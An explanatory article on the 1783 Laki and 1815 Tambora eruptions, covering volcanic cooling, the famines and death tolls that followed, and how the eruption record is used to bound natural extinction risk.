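# Laki 1783, Tambora 1815 and volcanic winters as precedents for global catastrophe

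## What did Laki and Tambora put into the air, and how did the weather change?

Laki is a row of volcanic fissures in southern Iceland that poured out lava and gas from June 1783 to February 1784. Tambora, a volcano on the Indonesian island of Sumbawa, exploded in April 1815. Both eruptions changed the weather thousands of kilometres away, and famine followed both, so they often come up in arguments about how much harm nature can do to humanity. The philosopher Toby Ord and other writers on catastrophic risk use the volcanic record to argue that natural threats to human survival are small. The cold years after big eruptions also stand in for worse events, such as nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities would cause after a nuclear war.

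In these debates, a global catastrophe is an event that seriously harms people across the world, whether or not civilisation survives. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Laki and Tambora are relevant to both because of volcanic winter, a cooling that lasts months to years and starts when volcanic sulphur in the upper atmosphere reflects sunlight.

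### How sulphur cools the ground

Volcanic cooling comes from gas, and ash contributes little. Rising magma gives off sulphur dioxide, which reacts with water in the air to form sulphate aerosol, a haze of fine sulphuric acid droplets. In the lower part of the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, nearly two-thirds of the gas converts in two to four weeks, according to *Atmospheric and environmental effects of the 1783–1784 Laki eruption* (Thordarson and Self, 2003). The droplets scatter sunlight back towards space, which cools the ground. They also absorb infrared radiation, which warms the surrounding air and can shift the winds.

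How long the cooling lasts depends mostly on how high the droplets are. In the troposphere, rain and settling clear them within days or weeks. In the stratosphere there is no rain, and they can stay for a year or more. The best-measured example is Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, which erupted on 15 June 1991. It released 18–19 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, of which about 10 million stayed in the stratosphere, according to *Conditional pathways-based climate attribution* (2024). The haze over the tropics was thickest that October and November, took about six months to reach the poles and was gone in 1993, according to *Spatio-temporal Multivariate Cluster Evolution Analysis for Detecting and Tracking Climate Impacts* (2024).

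Latitude matters because of the way the stratosphere circulates. Air there rises in the tropics and drifts slowly towards both poles, so a tropical eruption can shade most of the planet. Aerosol from a high-latitude volcano mostly stays in its own hemisphere, where it covers less ground but can cool that ground more. Büntgen, Di Cosmo and colleagues (2025), in *Volcanoes, Climate, and Society*, compared sulphur in ice cores with summer temperatures from tree rings for 38 eruptions between the years 1 and 1900, all of them at least roughly as sulphurous as Pinatubo. Among the 24 that most likely brought rapid cooling, the five in the northern middle and high latitudes lowered northern summer temperatures by 1.1 °C on average, and the 19 in the tropics by about 0.7 °C. (Five is not many.)

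Cooling also increases less than in proportion to the sulphur released. Tambora put about 3.5 times as much sulphur dioxide into the air as Pinatubo but blocked only about twice as much sunlight, according to Raible, Brönnimann and colleagues in *Tambora 1815 as a test case for high impact volcanic eruptions*. This is probably because droplets grow larger in a dense cloud, and larger droplets fall out sooner and reflect less sunlight per tonne.

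### The two eruptions in numbers

Volcanologists rank eruptions by magnitude, a scale on which each step up means ten times as much erupted mass. Tambora erupted roughly 100 billion tonnes, which makes it a magnitude 7. Laki's 40 billion tonnes would make it about a 6.6. A super-eruption has a magnitude of 8 or more, or at least about a trillion tonnes.

| | Laki | Tambora |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Iceland, 64° N | Indonesia, 8° S |
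| Duration | 8 months from 8 June 1783 | about a week, with the climax on 10–11 April 1815 |
| Magma | about 15 km³, nearly all lava | 30–50 km³, thrown out explosively |
| Sulphur dioxide | about 122 million tonnes | about 60 million tonnes, perhaps more |
| Where the gas went | about 80% to 9–13 km | mostly to 20–25 km |
| Aerosol aloft | about 25 million tonnes for over a year, north of 35° N | about three years, in both hemispheres |
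| Source | Thordarson and Self | Raible and colleagues |

Laki was the smaller eruption, but it released about twice as much sulphur dioxide as Tambora. Its magma gave off about 8 million tonnes of the gas per cubic kilometre, compared with about 2 million for Tambora's. Erupted mass is therefore a poor guide to cooling. Sulphur is a better guide but still an imperfect one, since 14 of the 38 sulphur-rich eruptions that Büntgen and colleagues examined were followed by no northern summer cooling distinguishable from ordinary variation.

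The sulphur figures come mainly from chemical analysis of the erupted material. Crystals that grew in the magma before an eruption trapped small samples of it with their original sulphur, and volcanic glass in the deposits holds the sulphur that remained afterwards. The difference, multiplied by the volume of magma, gives the amount of gas released. The volume is the least certain part of the Tambora estimate because much of the debris fell or flowed into the sea, and the figure of 60 million tonnes corresponds to the low end of the volume range. Ice cores provide a check on that figure. If Tambora released 3.5 times as much as Pinatubo's 18–19 million tonnes, the total would be about 65 million tonnes, which is close to the chemical estimate.

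Most of Laki's 122 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide did not stay in the air long enough to cause a volcanic winter. The eruption came in ten episodes over five months, each beginning with a few hours to a few days of explosions, followed by a longer period of quiet lava flow. About a fifth of the gas seeped from the lava and stayed low over southern Iceland. The rest rose to about the boundary between the troposphere and stratosphere, some 40 million tonnes of it in roughly the first week, and the jet stream carried it east. This gas could have made about 200 million tonnes of aerosol (the droplets weigh more than the gas because they take up oxygen and water). Thordarson and Self estimate that 175 million tonnes of the aerosol came down as acid rain and dry haze by the autumn.

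The remaining 25 million tonnes of aerosol stayed up, less than the same team's earlier estimate of 30–90 million. The figure comes from two methods, one based on the acid in Greenland ice and the other on how far the haze dimmed the sun and stars, each with an error of about 10 million tonnes. The lasting aerosol was therefore no heavier than the roughly 30 million tonnes from Pinatubo, but it covered less than half the area and was about twice as opaque.

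### The weather of 1783–84 and 1816

The Laki haze reached western Europe in mid-June 1783, thin and high at first. Between 22 and 24 June it thickened abruptly, because a stationary high-pressure system was drawing air down from the level of the jet stream to the ground. By 26 June almost all of Europe lay under what people called a dry fog, and by 1 July it had spread to the Altai mountains in central Asia, about 7,000 kilometres from the fissures. In places the haze dimmed the noon sun so much that people could look straight at it.

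July was very hot in western Europe, 1 to 3 °C above the average of the surrounding thirty years. When Thordarson and Self wrote, only July 1995 had been hotter in England. The heat was regional, though. Iceland was cool, snow fell in Poland on 23 June, and a cold, wet late summer ruined the rice in northern Japan.

The following winter was about 3 °C colder than average in Europe and the eastern United States. The Danube froze over at Vienna, and in February ice filled the Mississippi at New Orleans. George Washington complained that snow and ice had kept him at Mount Vernon from Christmas Eve to early March, according to State of the Planet (2011), a Columbia University news site. Annual temperatures at 29 stations in Europe and the north-eastern United States were then about 1.3 °C below average for three years. The estimated cooling for the whole Northern Hemisphere is 0.3–0.5 °C, based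 on six stations.

Tambora's effect on European and American weather came a year after the eruption, in the summer of 1816, the "year without a summer". *Disentangling the causes of the 1816 European year without a summer* (Schurer, Hegerl and colleagues, 2019) reports that the summer in central Europe was 1.7 °C colder than the long-term average and the coldest in a record that runs from 1766 to 2000. It was also wet, though 19 summers in the same record were wetter.

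Geneva lay near the centre of the cold, and an observer there read a thermometer twice a day. Afternoons were 3.8 °C colder than in normal years of the period and sunrises only 1.8 °C colder, as expected under heavier cloud. Rainfall rose by 80% because it rained on more days, with no increase in the heaviness of downpours. Across the Atlantic, Boston's summer was 3 °C below the 1961–1990 average. But St Petersburg was warmer than normal, and the whaling captain William Scoresby found unusually little ice in the Greenland Sea. The following winter was probably mild in northern Europe, as winters after large tropical eruptions tend to be.

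It is hard to say how much the whole planet cooled in 1816. Raible and colleagues estimate that the tropics and the northern middle and high latitudes were 0.4–0.8 °C cooler than in the previous thirty years. Climate models give a cooling of about 1 °C over the world's land. In noon temperatures from the logs of English East India Company ships, 1816 is the coldest year between 1794 and 1833 over much of the Atlantic and Indian Oceans, by about 0.6 °C. But records from the Southern Hemisphere show no clear cooling, even though ice cores suggest that at least half the aerosol went south.

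Büntgen and colleagues go further and find no substantial average summer cooling after Tambora, even across the northern middle and high latitudes. The choice of baseline probably explains part of the disagreement. An unidentified volcano had erupted in 1808 or 1809 and the early 1810s were already cold, so 1816 stands out less against the years just before it. Geography must also play a part, since the average combines the cold summers of Switzerland and New England with milder ones in Russia and western North America. The regional figures are much more certain than the global one.

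### Volcano or chance?

Cold seasons also come without eruptions, so the dates alone prove little. Ice cores show when sulphate fell and how much, although working back to the load in the stratosphere takes an assumption about how much of it ends up on the ice sheets. The density of tree rings tracks summer temperature in places that had no thermometers, but is nearly useless for winters. Early instruments cover Europe and a little of North America. (They are somewhat sparser for the 1810s than for the 1780s, because a network of up to 50 stations run from Mannheim closed in 1792 during the wars with France.)

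Historical records can't show what the weather would have been without an eruption, so researchers use climate models to estimate it. They run the same model many times with the eruption and many times without it, starting each run from slightly different weather. The difference between the two averages is the eruption's effect, and the spread among runs shows how much the weather varies by chance. In *Volcanic effects on climate*, Marshall, Maters and colleagues (2022) consider the global effects of stratospheric aerosol well understood but many of the regional effects uncertain. What people remember about 1783 and 1816 is mainly these regional effects.

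Zambri and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling the 1783-1784 Laki eruption in Iceland*, traced the heat of July 1783 to a blocking high over northern Europe, a stationary pressure system that kept cold air out. In their model, the eruption did not cause the high. The month might have been even hotter without Laki, according to a summary of the work in the Earth science magazine Eos. One older idea was that sulphur dioxide near the ground had acted as a greenhouse gas. Thordarson and Self object that Iceland and the Faroe Islands, which had the most gas, were cool, and that August had plenty of haze but no heatwave.

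Laki's role in the winter of 1783–84 is more contested. D'Arrigo and colleagues (2011), in *The anomalous winter of 1783-1784*, tested whether the cold came mainly from two natural climate swings occurring together. These were a negative phase of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that lets Arctic air into Europe and eastern North America, and an El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific. Using tree rings and similar records, they ranked that combination the second strongest in 600 years. The strongest was in the winter of 2009–10, which was harsh around the North Atlantic although no great eruption had preceded it. In their simulations, Laki's effects faded through the autumn of 1783 and the volcano played no key role in the winter, according to Live Science's *Iceland Volcano Cleared in Case in Extreme Winter of 1783-84*.

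Zambri's team ran 80 simulations and did not find that Laki caused the pressure pattern of December to February. They did find a robust effect in late winter and spring, and a higher chance of El Niño after the eruption. If the El Niño result holds, El Niño may be one of the ways Laki affected the winter rather than a rival explanation. Rutgers' headline, *Massive Laki volcano eruption led to unusually cold winter in Europe*, is much stronger than the paper's abstract, where the eruption only "aided" the cold by making El Niño more likely. Wieners and Hálfdanarson (2024), in *More poison than words can describe*, point out that researchers can only ever show that an eruption changed the odds of a particular season. On this evidence, the cold winter could well have happened without Laki, though Laki may have made it somewhat more likely or more severe.

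The evidence that Laki cooled the climate is stronger for the years 1784 to 1786 than for the winter of 1783–84. When Thordarson and Self listed the four coldest years at each station between 1768 and 1798, those three years appeared far more often than any others. The winters of 1788–89 and 1794–95 appeared nearly as often as that of 1783–84, which is another reason not to rely on that winter as evidence. But most of the aerosol had gone by late summer 1784, so it cannot have directly blocked sunlight in 1785 or 1786. Thordarson and Self hypothesize that two summers of haze over the Arctic weakened the jet stream and that the climate took another two years to recover. Tree rings also seem to support cooling, since Laki is one of only five eruptions that coincide with poor growth in all seven of the most temperature-sensitive regional series that Büntgen and colleagues used. However, acid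 haze also damages trees, and Thordarson and Self attribute the narrow rings of 1783 in Scandinavia and Alaska to pollution.

Tambora's role in the weather of 1816 is much clearer, at least for the cold. Schurer and colleagues identified the ten other summers whose air pressure patterns over Europe and the North Atlantic were most like that of 1816. Those summers were about as wet as 1816 but only 0.4 °C colder than average, so the pressure pattern accounts for the rain and about a quarter of the cold. They then used two climate models to estimate how often central Europe has a summer as cold as 1816. In the first model, such a summer occurred once in 855 years without Tambora and once in 8.6 years with it, so the eruption made it about 100 times as likely. In the second, it occurred once in 57 years without the eruption and once in 2 years with it, making it about 29 times as likely, or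 between 13 and 44 times for low and high estimates of the aerosol.

The often-repeated "up to 100 times" is thus the top of a wide range. Much of that range comes from differences between the two models' estimates of how rare such a summer would be without an eruption. In both models, the eruption's effect on the cold is still far larger than chance would explain. The eruption made the rain only 1.5 to 3 times likelier. The low pressure that brought the rain became about 2.5 times likelier in one model and no likelier in the other, so Tambora may not have affected the pressure pattern that made the summer so wet.

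## How many people died, and what killed them?

Iceland had 49,609 people at the start of 1783 and 40,381 at the start of 1786, a fall of nearly a fifth. Part of the fall came from a drop in births, which is usual in famines. Wieners and Hálfdanarson count about 11,000 deaths in 1784 and 1785, compared with around 3,000 in two normal years. That gives about 8,000 excess deaths, or a sixth of the population.

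Some of the higher figures probably come from confusing deaths with the fall in population. Kleemann (2023), in *1783 – A Year of Wonders*, writes that a fifth of Icelanders perished. Tanguy, Ribière and colleagues (1998), in *Victims from volcanic eruptions*, list two totals for Laki, 10,521 and 9,367. The lower one is very close to the population fall of 9,228 in the census figures.

The lava itself, which erupted in uninhabited highlands, killed nobody. Lava, floods, ash and blowing sand drove people from 42 farms, less than 1% of the farms in Iceland.

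### From ash to hunger

Most Icelanders lived off cows and sheep, and dairy products supplied about half their calories. Laki's fine ash carried some 90,000 tonnes of fluorine, which fell over nearly the whole country. Animals swallowed it with the grass, and it softened their bones and caused growths on them. The acid haze also withered the grass, so there was less hay, yet animals needed 1.3 to 3 times the usual amount, according to *Haze, Hunger, Hesitation* (Wieners 2020). Near the volcano, sheep began to die within two weeks. Elsewhere the deaths took months to begin, but milk yields fell by half or more as soon as the haze arrived.

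Iceland had 278,994 sheep and 35,860 cattle in 1703, and 64,459 sheep and 16,592 cattle in 1785. The 1703 baseline predates the eruption by 80 years, and cold weather in 1782 had already killed animals in the north and east. Still, comparing the 1785 counts with the average of the 1703 and 1795 counts also gives a loss of about three-quarters of the sheep and half of the cattle and horses.

Across counties, livestock losses correlated only weakly with human mortality, at 0.41 or 0.21 depending on how Wieners and Hálfdanarson measured mortality. Access to fish explains much of the mismatch. There is no sign that the eruption harmed sea fish, and although haze kept many boats ashore in the summer of 1783, catches in the south-west and west were not unusually bad the following winter and spring. People there who had lost their animals could mostly get through the first winter.

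North-east Iceland had few reserves when the eruption began, after two harsh winters. By the spring of 1783, only three cows were reportedly left on one northern peninsula. Sea ice then hampered the spring fishing of 1784. Northern farmers normally travelled west in winter to fish or barter for dried fish, but many now lacked the goods, horses and healthy men they needed for the trip. Between April and June 1784, deaths in the north-east were 24 times the normal number.

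Many of the survivors walked to the fishing districts, which helped to move the famine there. The commissioner of one western county complained of hundreds of weakened refugees, while 50 boats stood idle for lack of the able-bodied northerners who usually crewed them. A wet summer in 1784 spoiled the hay in the south-west. Deaths peaked again in March 1785, this time mainly in the south and west, and disease played a much larger part. Pastors called the most common illness *landfarsótt*, roughly "land-travelling disease", but nobody knows what it was. It killed mostly the very young and the old, in farmers' families as well as among paupers, whereas hunger killed more farmhands and people in their prime.

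Some of the deaths recorded in the fishing districts were of migrants from elsewhere, because pastors recorded migrants where they buried them. The Westfjords in the far north-west, which had fish and no reported ash layer, were the least affected, with about 2.5 times the normal number of deaths over the two years. Þingeyjarsýsla, the worst-hit county of the north-east, had 8.5 times the normal number.

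### Why Danish help came late

Iceland was a Danish dependency, and the government in Copenhagen was willing in principle to send food, but news of the eruption only reached the outside world around the end of August 1783. Wieners argues that officials on both sides then wasted the remaining time through caution. Local officials were slow to ask for help and didn't dare use their power to ban food exports without Copenhagen's consent. Officials in Copenhagen didn't want to act decisively on incomplete reports.

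The first relief arrived in July 1784, after the worst months in the north-east. It was about 440 tonnes of grain, or two weeks of extra food for the whole country. In the same year merchants exported 1,200 tonnes of fish. If a kilogram of dried fish feeds someone about as well as a kilogram of grain, those exports would have fed Iceland for more than five weeks. An export ban could not have saved the people who starved in the spring of 1784, but it might have saved many of those who died the following winter.

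If the aim was to prevent starvation, the money also went to the wrong people. The government gave cash to farmers and refugees from near the fissures but not to others in need, probably because lava was a more spectacular disaster than hunger.

### Did haze or fluorine kill people directly?

Since the 1970s, some researchers have suggested that polluted air or fluorine killed Icelanders directly, in addition to those who died of famine and disease. Wieners and Hálfdanarson tested this against county tables of births and deaths from about 1770 to the end of the 1780s, and against parish registers for 1782–87. The registers provided nearly 5,000 individual burial records, many with a presumed cause of death.

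Deaths from haze should have come in the summer and autumn of 1783, when the air was worst. But 1,227 people died in Iceland that year, fewer than in an average year. Although many people complained of trouble breathing, respiratory illness accounted for 3.2% of deaths in the second half of the year, compared with 3.0% a year earlier.

Wieners and Hálfdanarson also checked whether an otherwise healthy year could have hidden some haze deaths. Modelling by Balkanski and colleagues (2018) implies that haze killed about 400 people in Iceland between June and September. Without those deaths, the death rate for 1783 would have been 16 per 1,000, but the lowest rate in any year from 1750 to 1800 was 18.5. The remaining deaths would also have had a very odd seasonal pattern. The two researchers conclude that haze probably killed fewer than 200 people in 1783.

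Estimated fluorine intake from water, milk and ash falls far below a lethal dose. Animal experiments suggest that a person weighing 50 kg would have to take in at least 750 milligrams a day for half a year to die of it. Three litres a day of the most contaminated river water measured after eruptions of Hekla, another Icelandic volcano, would supply 42 milligrams. Milk might have added 8 milligrams, and breathing in ash 0.03. The calculation leaves out wild plants because there are no data on how much fluorine they held. Farmers in one northern county tried to live on "moss and water" in the summer of 1783 (the moss was a lichen), but deaths there rose only months after they had gone back to meat and grain.

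The symptoms also fit scurvy better than fluorine poisoning. Witnesses described black, swollen gums and lost teeth, and patients improved when they ate food containing vitamin C. Of the 99 deaths that pastors attributed to scurvy, 88 were in one fishing county, where people ate a lot of fish and livestock losses were the lowest in Iceland. Archaeologists have found no signs of fluorine poisoning in skeletons from the period.

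This is good evidence that hunger and disease caused nearly all the deaths. The evidence is weakest near the fissures, where exposure was highest, because no usable parish registers survive from that county. Jón Steingrímsson, a pastor who lived there, described breathing trouble in detail and reported many deaths in early 1784, but did not connect the two. Bad air may also have weakened people who later died of something else, but we can't tell from the burial records whether it did.

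### Laki deaths in England, France and Egypt

The idea that the haze killed people came from English and French parish registers. Grattan and colleagues (2003) found that deaths in England from July to September 1783 were 29% above the long-run average. Witham and Oppenheimer (2004) estimated 11,500 excess deaths there in August and September, and another 8,200 in January and February 1784. The total of 19,700 is more than twice the excess in Iceland, though England had far more people. In a set of French parishes, deaths from June to September 1783 were 32% above average.

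Deaths do seem to have risen in the late summer of 1783, but pollution is a poor explanation. Thick haze covered England from late June, but deaths were almost normal in July and peaked in September. In the London smog of 1952, deaths rose within a day. Deaths in 1783 also varied greatly between neighbouring parishes, which fits an outbreak of disease better than a haze that had spread evenly at high altitude before sinking. Balkanski and colleagues modelled the haze over the French parishes and estimated that it raised the risk of death by only 0.4 to 3%.

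Witham and Oppenheimer estimated that the hot July accounted for about a third of the first English mortality peak and the cold winter for about half of the second. That leaves nearly 12,000 deaths unexplained, though their method was crude. Even the deaths from heat and cold are hard to attribute to Laki, since the eruption probably did not cause the heat and may not have caused the cold.

The size of the crisis is also in doubt. Hellman (2021), using a larger set of registers, counted 58,943 deaths in the English sample for 1783, which is well within the ordinary variation of about 3,200 either side of the 1770–99 average of 58,298. Wales, however, had its two deadliest years of the period in 1783 and 1784. Kleemann notes that an earlier thesis by Sabina Michnowicz also found no surge in British deaths that could be linked to Laki. On this evidence, any figure for Laki's victims in western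 Europe is a guess, and a very low one is defensible.

Egypt may have added far more deaths to the total. The Nile flood depends on summer rain in the Ethiopian highlands. In climate simulations by Oman and colleagues (2006), Laki cooled the northern continents, which weakened the African monsoon that brings this rain. The Nile ran low in 1783 and 1784, and famine followed. The French traveller Volney wrote that Egypt lost a sixth of its people to death or flight. If the population was about three million, itself a rough guess, that would be a loss of half a million people, about sixty times the excess deaths in Iceland.

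Adding half a million to Laki's toll would be a mistake, though, because Volney's number is a traveller's estimate that includes people who left, and plague was also killing Egyptians in the same years. The physical mechanism is plausible, but Wieners and Hálfdanarson say only that Laki might have caused the famine or made it worse.

### The death toll near Tambora

On Sumbawa, most of the immediate deaths came from pyroclastic flows, avalanches of hot gas and ash that ran down every side of Tambora and into the sea. Stamford Raffles, who then governed Java for the British, reported about 12,000 direct deaths. The Swiss naturalist Heinrich Zollinger, who spent several months on Sumbawa three decades later, estimated 10,100. Tanguy and colleagues estimate 11,000.

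Far more people died in the following months, after ash had buried the fields. Zollinger put the deaths from hunger and disease at 47,825, including 10,000 on the neighbouring island of Lombok. Tanguy and colleagues round this up to 49,000, for a total of about 60,000. The US government's list of major eruptions (NOAA, 2024) gives the same total.

Another common figure, 92,000, comes from a mistake. In 1949 a writer named Petroeschevsky replaced Zollinger's 10,000 deaths on Lombok with 44,000, a number from the 19th-century naturalist Franz Junghuhn. Junghuhn had made no study of his own, and the account he relied on gave no precise number of victims. Tanguy and colleagues call the 44,000 "entirely unfounded". Adding it to 10,100 direct deaths and 37,825 deaths from hunger and disease on Sumbawa gives 91,925. Oregon State University still includes the figure in its *deadliest eruption* list.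 It took the figure from a 1984 handbook and warns that such numbers are best guesses.

The most-cited total today is 71,000 deaths. VolcanoDB's *Mount Tambora 1815* traces it to a 2003 review by the volcanologist Clive Oppenheimer, and puts direct deaths at 11,000–12,000. The lower estimate includes about the same number of direct deaths, so nearly all of the extra 11,000 must be deaths from hunger and disease. Published estimates run up to 121,000, according to National Geographic (2015).

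A total above 60,000 is quite plausible, because Zollinger's figures cover only Sumbawa and Lombok. Crops failed and disease spread on Bali and parts of Java too, but nobody has a sound way to estimate the deaths there. The Dutch East Indies had no legal requirement to register deaths, so even the precise-looking figure of 47,825 is an estimate. The evidence supports little more precision than "at least 60,000, perhaps 100,000" deaths.

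### Hunger in Europe, 1816–17

The cold and rain of 1816 ruined harvests across western and central Europe. Most crops in the hills never ripened, and in the lowlands the wet damaged grain and potatoes, which then rotted in storage. Growers in France and Switzerland picked the few surviving grapes in early November, when they were still hard and green. But harvests in Scandinavia were almost normal, and Russia had enough for Emperor Alexander I to send grain and money west (Luterbacher and Pfister 2015, *The year without a summer*).

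Grain prices in 1817 depended on transport as well as on the harvest. They rose only modestly in ports such as London and Hamburg, which could import by sea, but soared inland, where animals or people had to tow grain boats upstream. Kraków, where the harvest was average, had some of the smallest increases.

Eastern Switzerland was among the worst-hit places, in good part for political reasons. Many people there worked in textiles and relied on grain from southern Germany, but the German rulers banned grain exports because they feared riots at home. The west of Switzerland grew grain and had only mild shortages. In Iceland, trade decisions also made the hunger worse, but in nearly the opposite way, because officials let food leave a starving country.

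The Napoleonic Wars and their end in 1815 had already left many people poor. Armies had used up food stores, governments were in debt, and discharged soldiers were looking for work. Peace also ended Napoleon's blockade of British trade, and cheap machine-made British yarn and cloth then undercut hand spinners and weavers on the Continent. Many families could not afford bread at 1817 prices even where it was available. Nobody knows how many people would have gone hungry after an equally bad summer in a more prosperous decade.

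Private charity helped in some places. In St Gallen, in eastern Switzerland, a girl gave a pastor 25 gulden for the poor, worth about 4,400 Swiss francs today. He mentioned it in a sermon, and so many gifts followed that he had to hire a man with a donkey to hand them out. Emigration helped relatively few people. Fewer than 60,000 Europeans crossed the Atlantic, mostly from Britain and Ireland. Most of the hungry Germans and Swiss could not afford the trip down the Rhine to a port.

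Typhus probably killed more people than outright starvation. Lice carry it, and it spreads when hungry people travel and crowd together. Ireland had a severe epidemic from 1816 to 1819, and the usual estimate is about 65,000 deaths. Ireland did not register deaths until 1864, so nobody can check that number, and there is no reliable total for Europe as a whole. The unusually small number of births in 1817 and 1818, another sign of the crisis, is better documented.

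Only some of these deaths can be attributed to Tambora. The eruption made the cold much more likely but the rain only somewhat more likely, and rain did much of the damage in the lowlands. Raible and colleagues also mention famines in China and North America, where Tambora's share of the deaths is similarly hard to determine.

The link to cholera is weaker still. In *Tambora* (2014), Gillen D'Arcy Wood connects the eruption to the cholera pandemic that began in Bengal in 1817 and spread across much of Asia. Wood proposes that Tambora disrupted the monsoon, and that drought followed by floods changed the waters of the Ganges delta in a way that favoured a new strain of the bacterium. The first step has some support, since climate models produce weaker summer monsoons after an eruption of Tambora's size. But cholera was in Bengal long before 1815, nobody has samples that would show a new strain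 emerging, and the movement of troops and traders can explain the spread. The link remains a hypothesis, so the millions who later died of cholera do not belong in Tambora's death toll.

### Deaths as a share of population

Only Iceland has good figures for both deaths and population. If Sumbawa had roughly 170,000 people before the eruption, its death rate was higher than Iceland's. Nobody knows how many people lived on Lombok, so the table assumes it had as many as Sumbawa. The last row assumes a million deaths far from Tambora, a number set deliberately high to see how much it would matter.

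| | Deaths | Population before | Share | Quality of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland, 1784–85 | 8,000 | 49,609 | 16% | both good |
| Sumbawa | 48,000 | 170,000 | 28% | deaths a rough estimate, population a guess |
| Sumbawa and Lombok | 58,000 | 340,000 | 17% | deaths a rough estimate, population mostly a guess |
| World, deaths near Tambora only | 60,000–121,000 | 1 billion | 0.006–0.012% | deaths uncertain, population approximate |
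| World, with a million more deaths elsewhere | 1.1 million | 1 billion | 0.1% | deaths invented for comparison |

The shares for the islands could easily be wrong by a third or more. If Sumbawa had 220,000 people, its share would drop to 22%. Errors in the world figure matter much less in practice. About 30 in every 1,000 Icelanders died in a normal year. If the rate was the same elsewhere, about 30 million people died worldwide in a normal year, and a million extra deaths would have raised that by about 3% for one year.

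## Does humanity's survival so far show that the risk from volcanoes is small?

Even on high estimates of its death toll, Tambora killed only about 0.1% of the people then alive. A larger eruption could do much more harm, and two cases are little evidence of how often the worst ones happen. Writers on existential risk therefore turn to the much longer record of *Homo sapiens*, which has survived volcanic eruptions for at least 200,000 years.

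### The argument from survival

Ord gave a short version of the argument in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020). Our species has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 1 in 540 million. So the natural risk is almost certainly below 1% per century, provided it hasn't been rising.

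Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall set out the full version of the argument in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). They assume that humanity faces a constant yearly extinction rate, μ, from all natural causes combined, including undiscovered ones. The chance of surviving T years is then e^(−μT), where e is about 2.718. The higher μ is, the less likely humanity was to survive as long as it has.

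Suppose humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years was one in a million. Then μT is 13.8 (the natural logarithm of a million), and dividing by 200,000 gives an extinction rate μ of 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,000 a year. If the chance was 1 in 10, μT is 2.3 and μ is about 1 in 87,000 a year. These rates are about 1 in 140 and 1 in 870 per century.

Both numbers are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far lower. The evidence for one is also much stronger than for the other. If the natural extinction risk were above 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, which is why Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call a risk that high almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been about 1 in 10, and events with those odds are common. These chances of survival are not the probabilities that the true rate exceeds each bound,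 which also depend on how plausible high rates were before taking our survival into account.

A longer record lowers the ceilings in proportion:

| Start of the record | Years | Ceiling per century, 1-in-10 luck | Ceiling per century, one-in-a-million luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 140 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 230 |
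| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 430 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 1,400 |

The last row is the most reassuring but also the least convincing, because every species of *Homo* except ours has died out. The survival of the genus is therefore weak evidence that any one species in it is safe.

Laki and Tambora barely change these estimates. The 32 years between them lengthen a 200,000-year record by 0.016%, which lowers the looser ceiling on the risk from 1 in 86,859 a year to 1 in 86,873. Counting eruptions instead of years also provides only weak evidence that the risk is small, because even if each eruption had had a 68% chance of wiping out humanity, people would have had a 1-in-10 chance of surviving both.

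Laki and Tambora do provide evidence of how much harm an eruption of known size can do. Fossils show that people survived earlier eruptions, but a disaster that killed a third of humanity might leave no trace in them if the population recovered quickly. The records for 1783 and 1815 include temperatures, grain prices and, in Iceland, burial registers.

### How often large eruptions happen

Another way to estimate the risk is to multiply the chance of a large eruption by the chance that it causes a catastrophe. The first factor depends on the recurrence interval, the average number of years between eruptions of at least a given size. If that interval is R years and eruptions happen at random, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − e^(−100/R).

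| Size and type of record | Recurrence interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 7, ice cores | 625 years | 15%, or 1 in 7 |
| Magnitude 7, rocks | 1,200 years (680–2,100) | 8%, or 1 in 13 |
| Magnitude 8, ice cores | 15,000 years | 0.7%, or 1 in 150 |
| Magnitude 8, rocks | 17,000 years (5,200–48,000) | 0.6%, or 1 in 170 |

The often-quoted "1 in 6" chance of an eruption like Tambora's this century comes from dividing 100 years by the 625-year interval, which gives 0.16. The exact chance of at least one eruption is slightly lower because some centuries would have more than one.

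The interval between eruptions estimated from ice cores is about half what researchers previously thought, according to Envirotec's *Maxed out on disaster yet* (2022). Geologists miss some eruptions because old deposits erode or get buried. But ice cores record sulphur, not erupted mass, so the ice-core figures count eruptions that released as much sulphur as a typical magnitude 7 or 8 eruption. This makes the figures more useful for predicting cooling but less useful for predicting ash. They also come from ice between 60,000 and 9,000 years old, and melting ice sheets may have made eruptions more frequent during part of that period.

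The magnitude 8 figures are much less certain. The ice-core interval is based on only three eruptions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list an older estimate of 1.1 million years between eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres, about 65 times as long as the newer estimate from rocks. The newer estimate fits the known eruptions better. Baum's *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) lists four eruptions at or above the threshold in the last 100,000 years, or one every 25,000 years, not counting any that geologists have missed.

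If super-eruptions come every 17,000 years, humanity has lived through about a dozen. Had each been certain to kill everyone, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would have been about 1 in 130,000, so at least some of them must be survivable. The record is too short to show more than that. Even if each super-eruption had a 17% chance of causing extinction, humanity would have had a 1-in-10 chance of surviving all twelve. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that the frequency of super-eruptions exceeds their strictest ceiling, 1 in 14,000 a year, but 1 in 17,000 is slightly below it, though above their ceiling of 1 in 87,000.

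### Ord's estimate

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a super-eruption at about 1 in 10,000 over the next hundred years. The estimate covers the permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Ord thinks a super-eruption could starve enough people to bring down civilisation. He thinks the survivors would probably rebuild it, but most of the existential risk comes from the chance that they never would.

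This makes volcanoes the largest natural danger on Ord's list. Wiblin and colleagues cite the book for the estimate that a super-eruption is 100 times as likely to cause a civilisation-threatening catastrophe as asteroids and comets combined.

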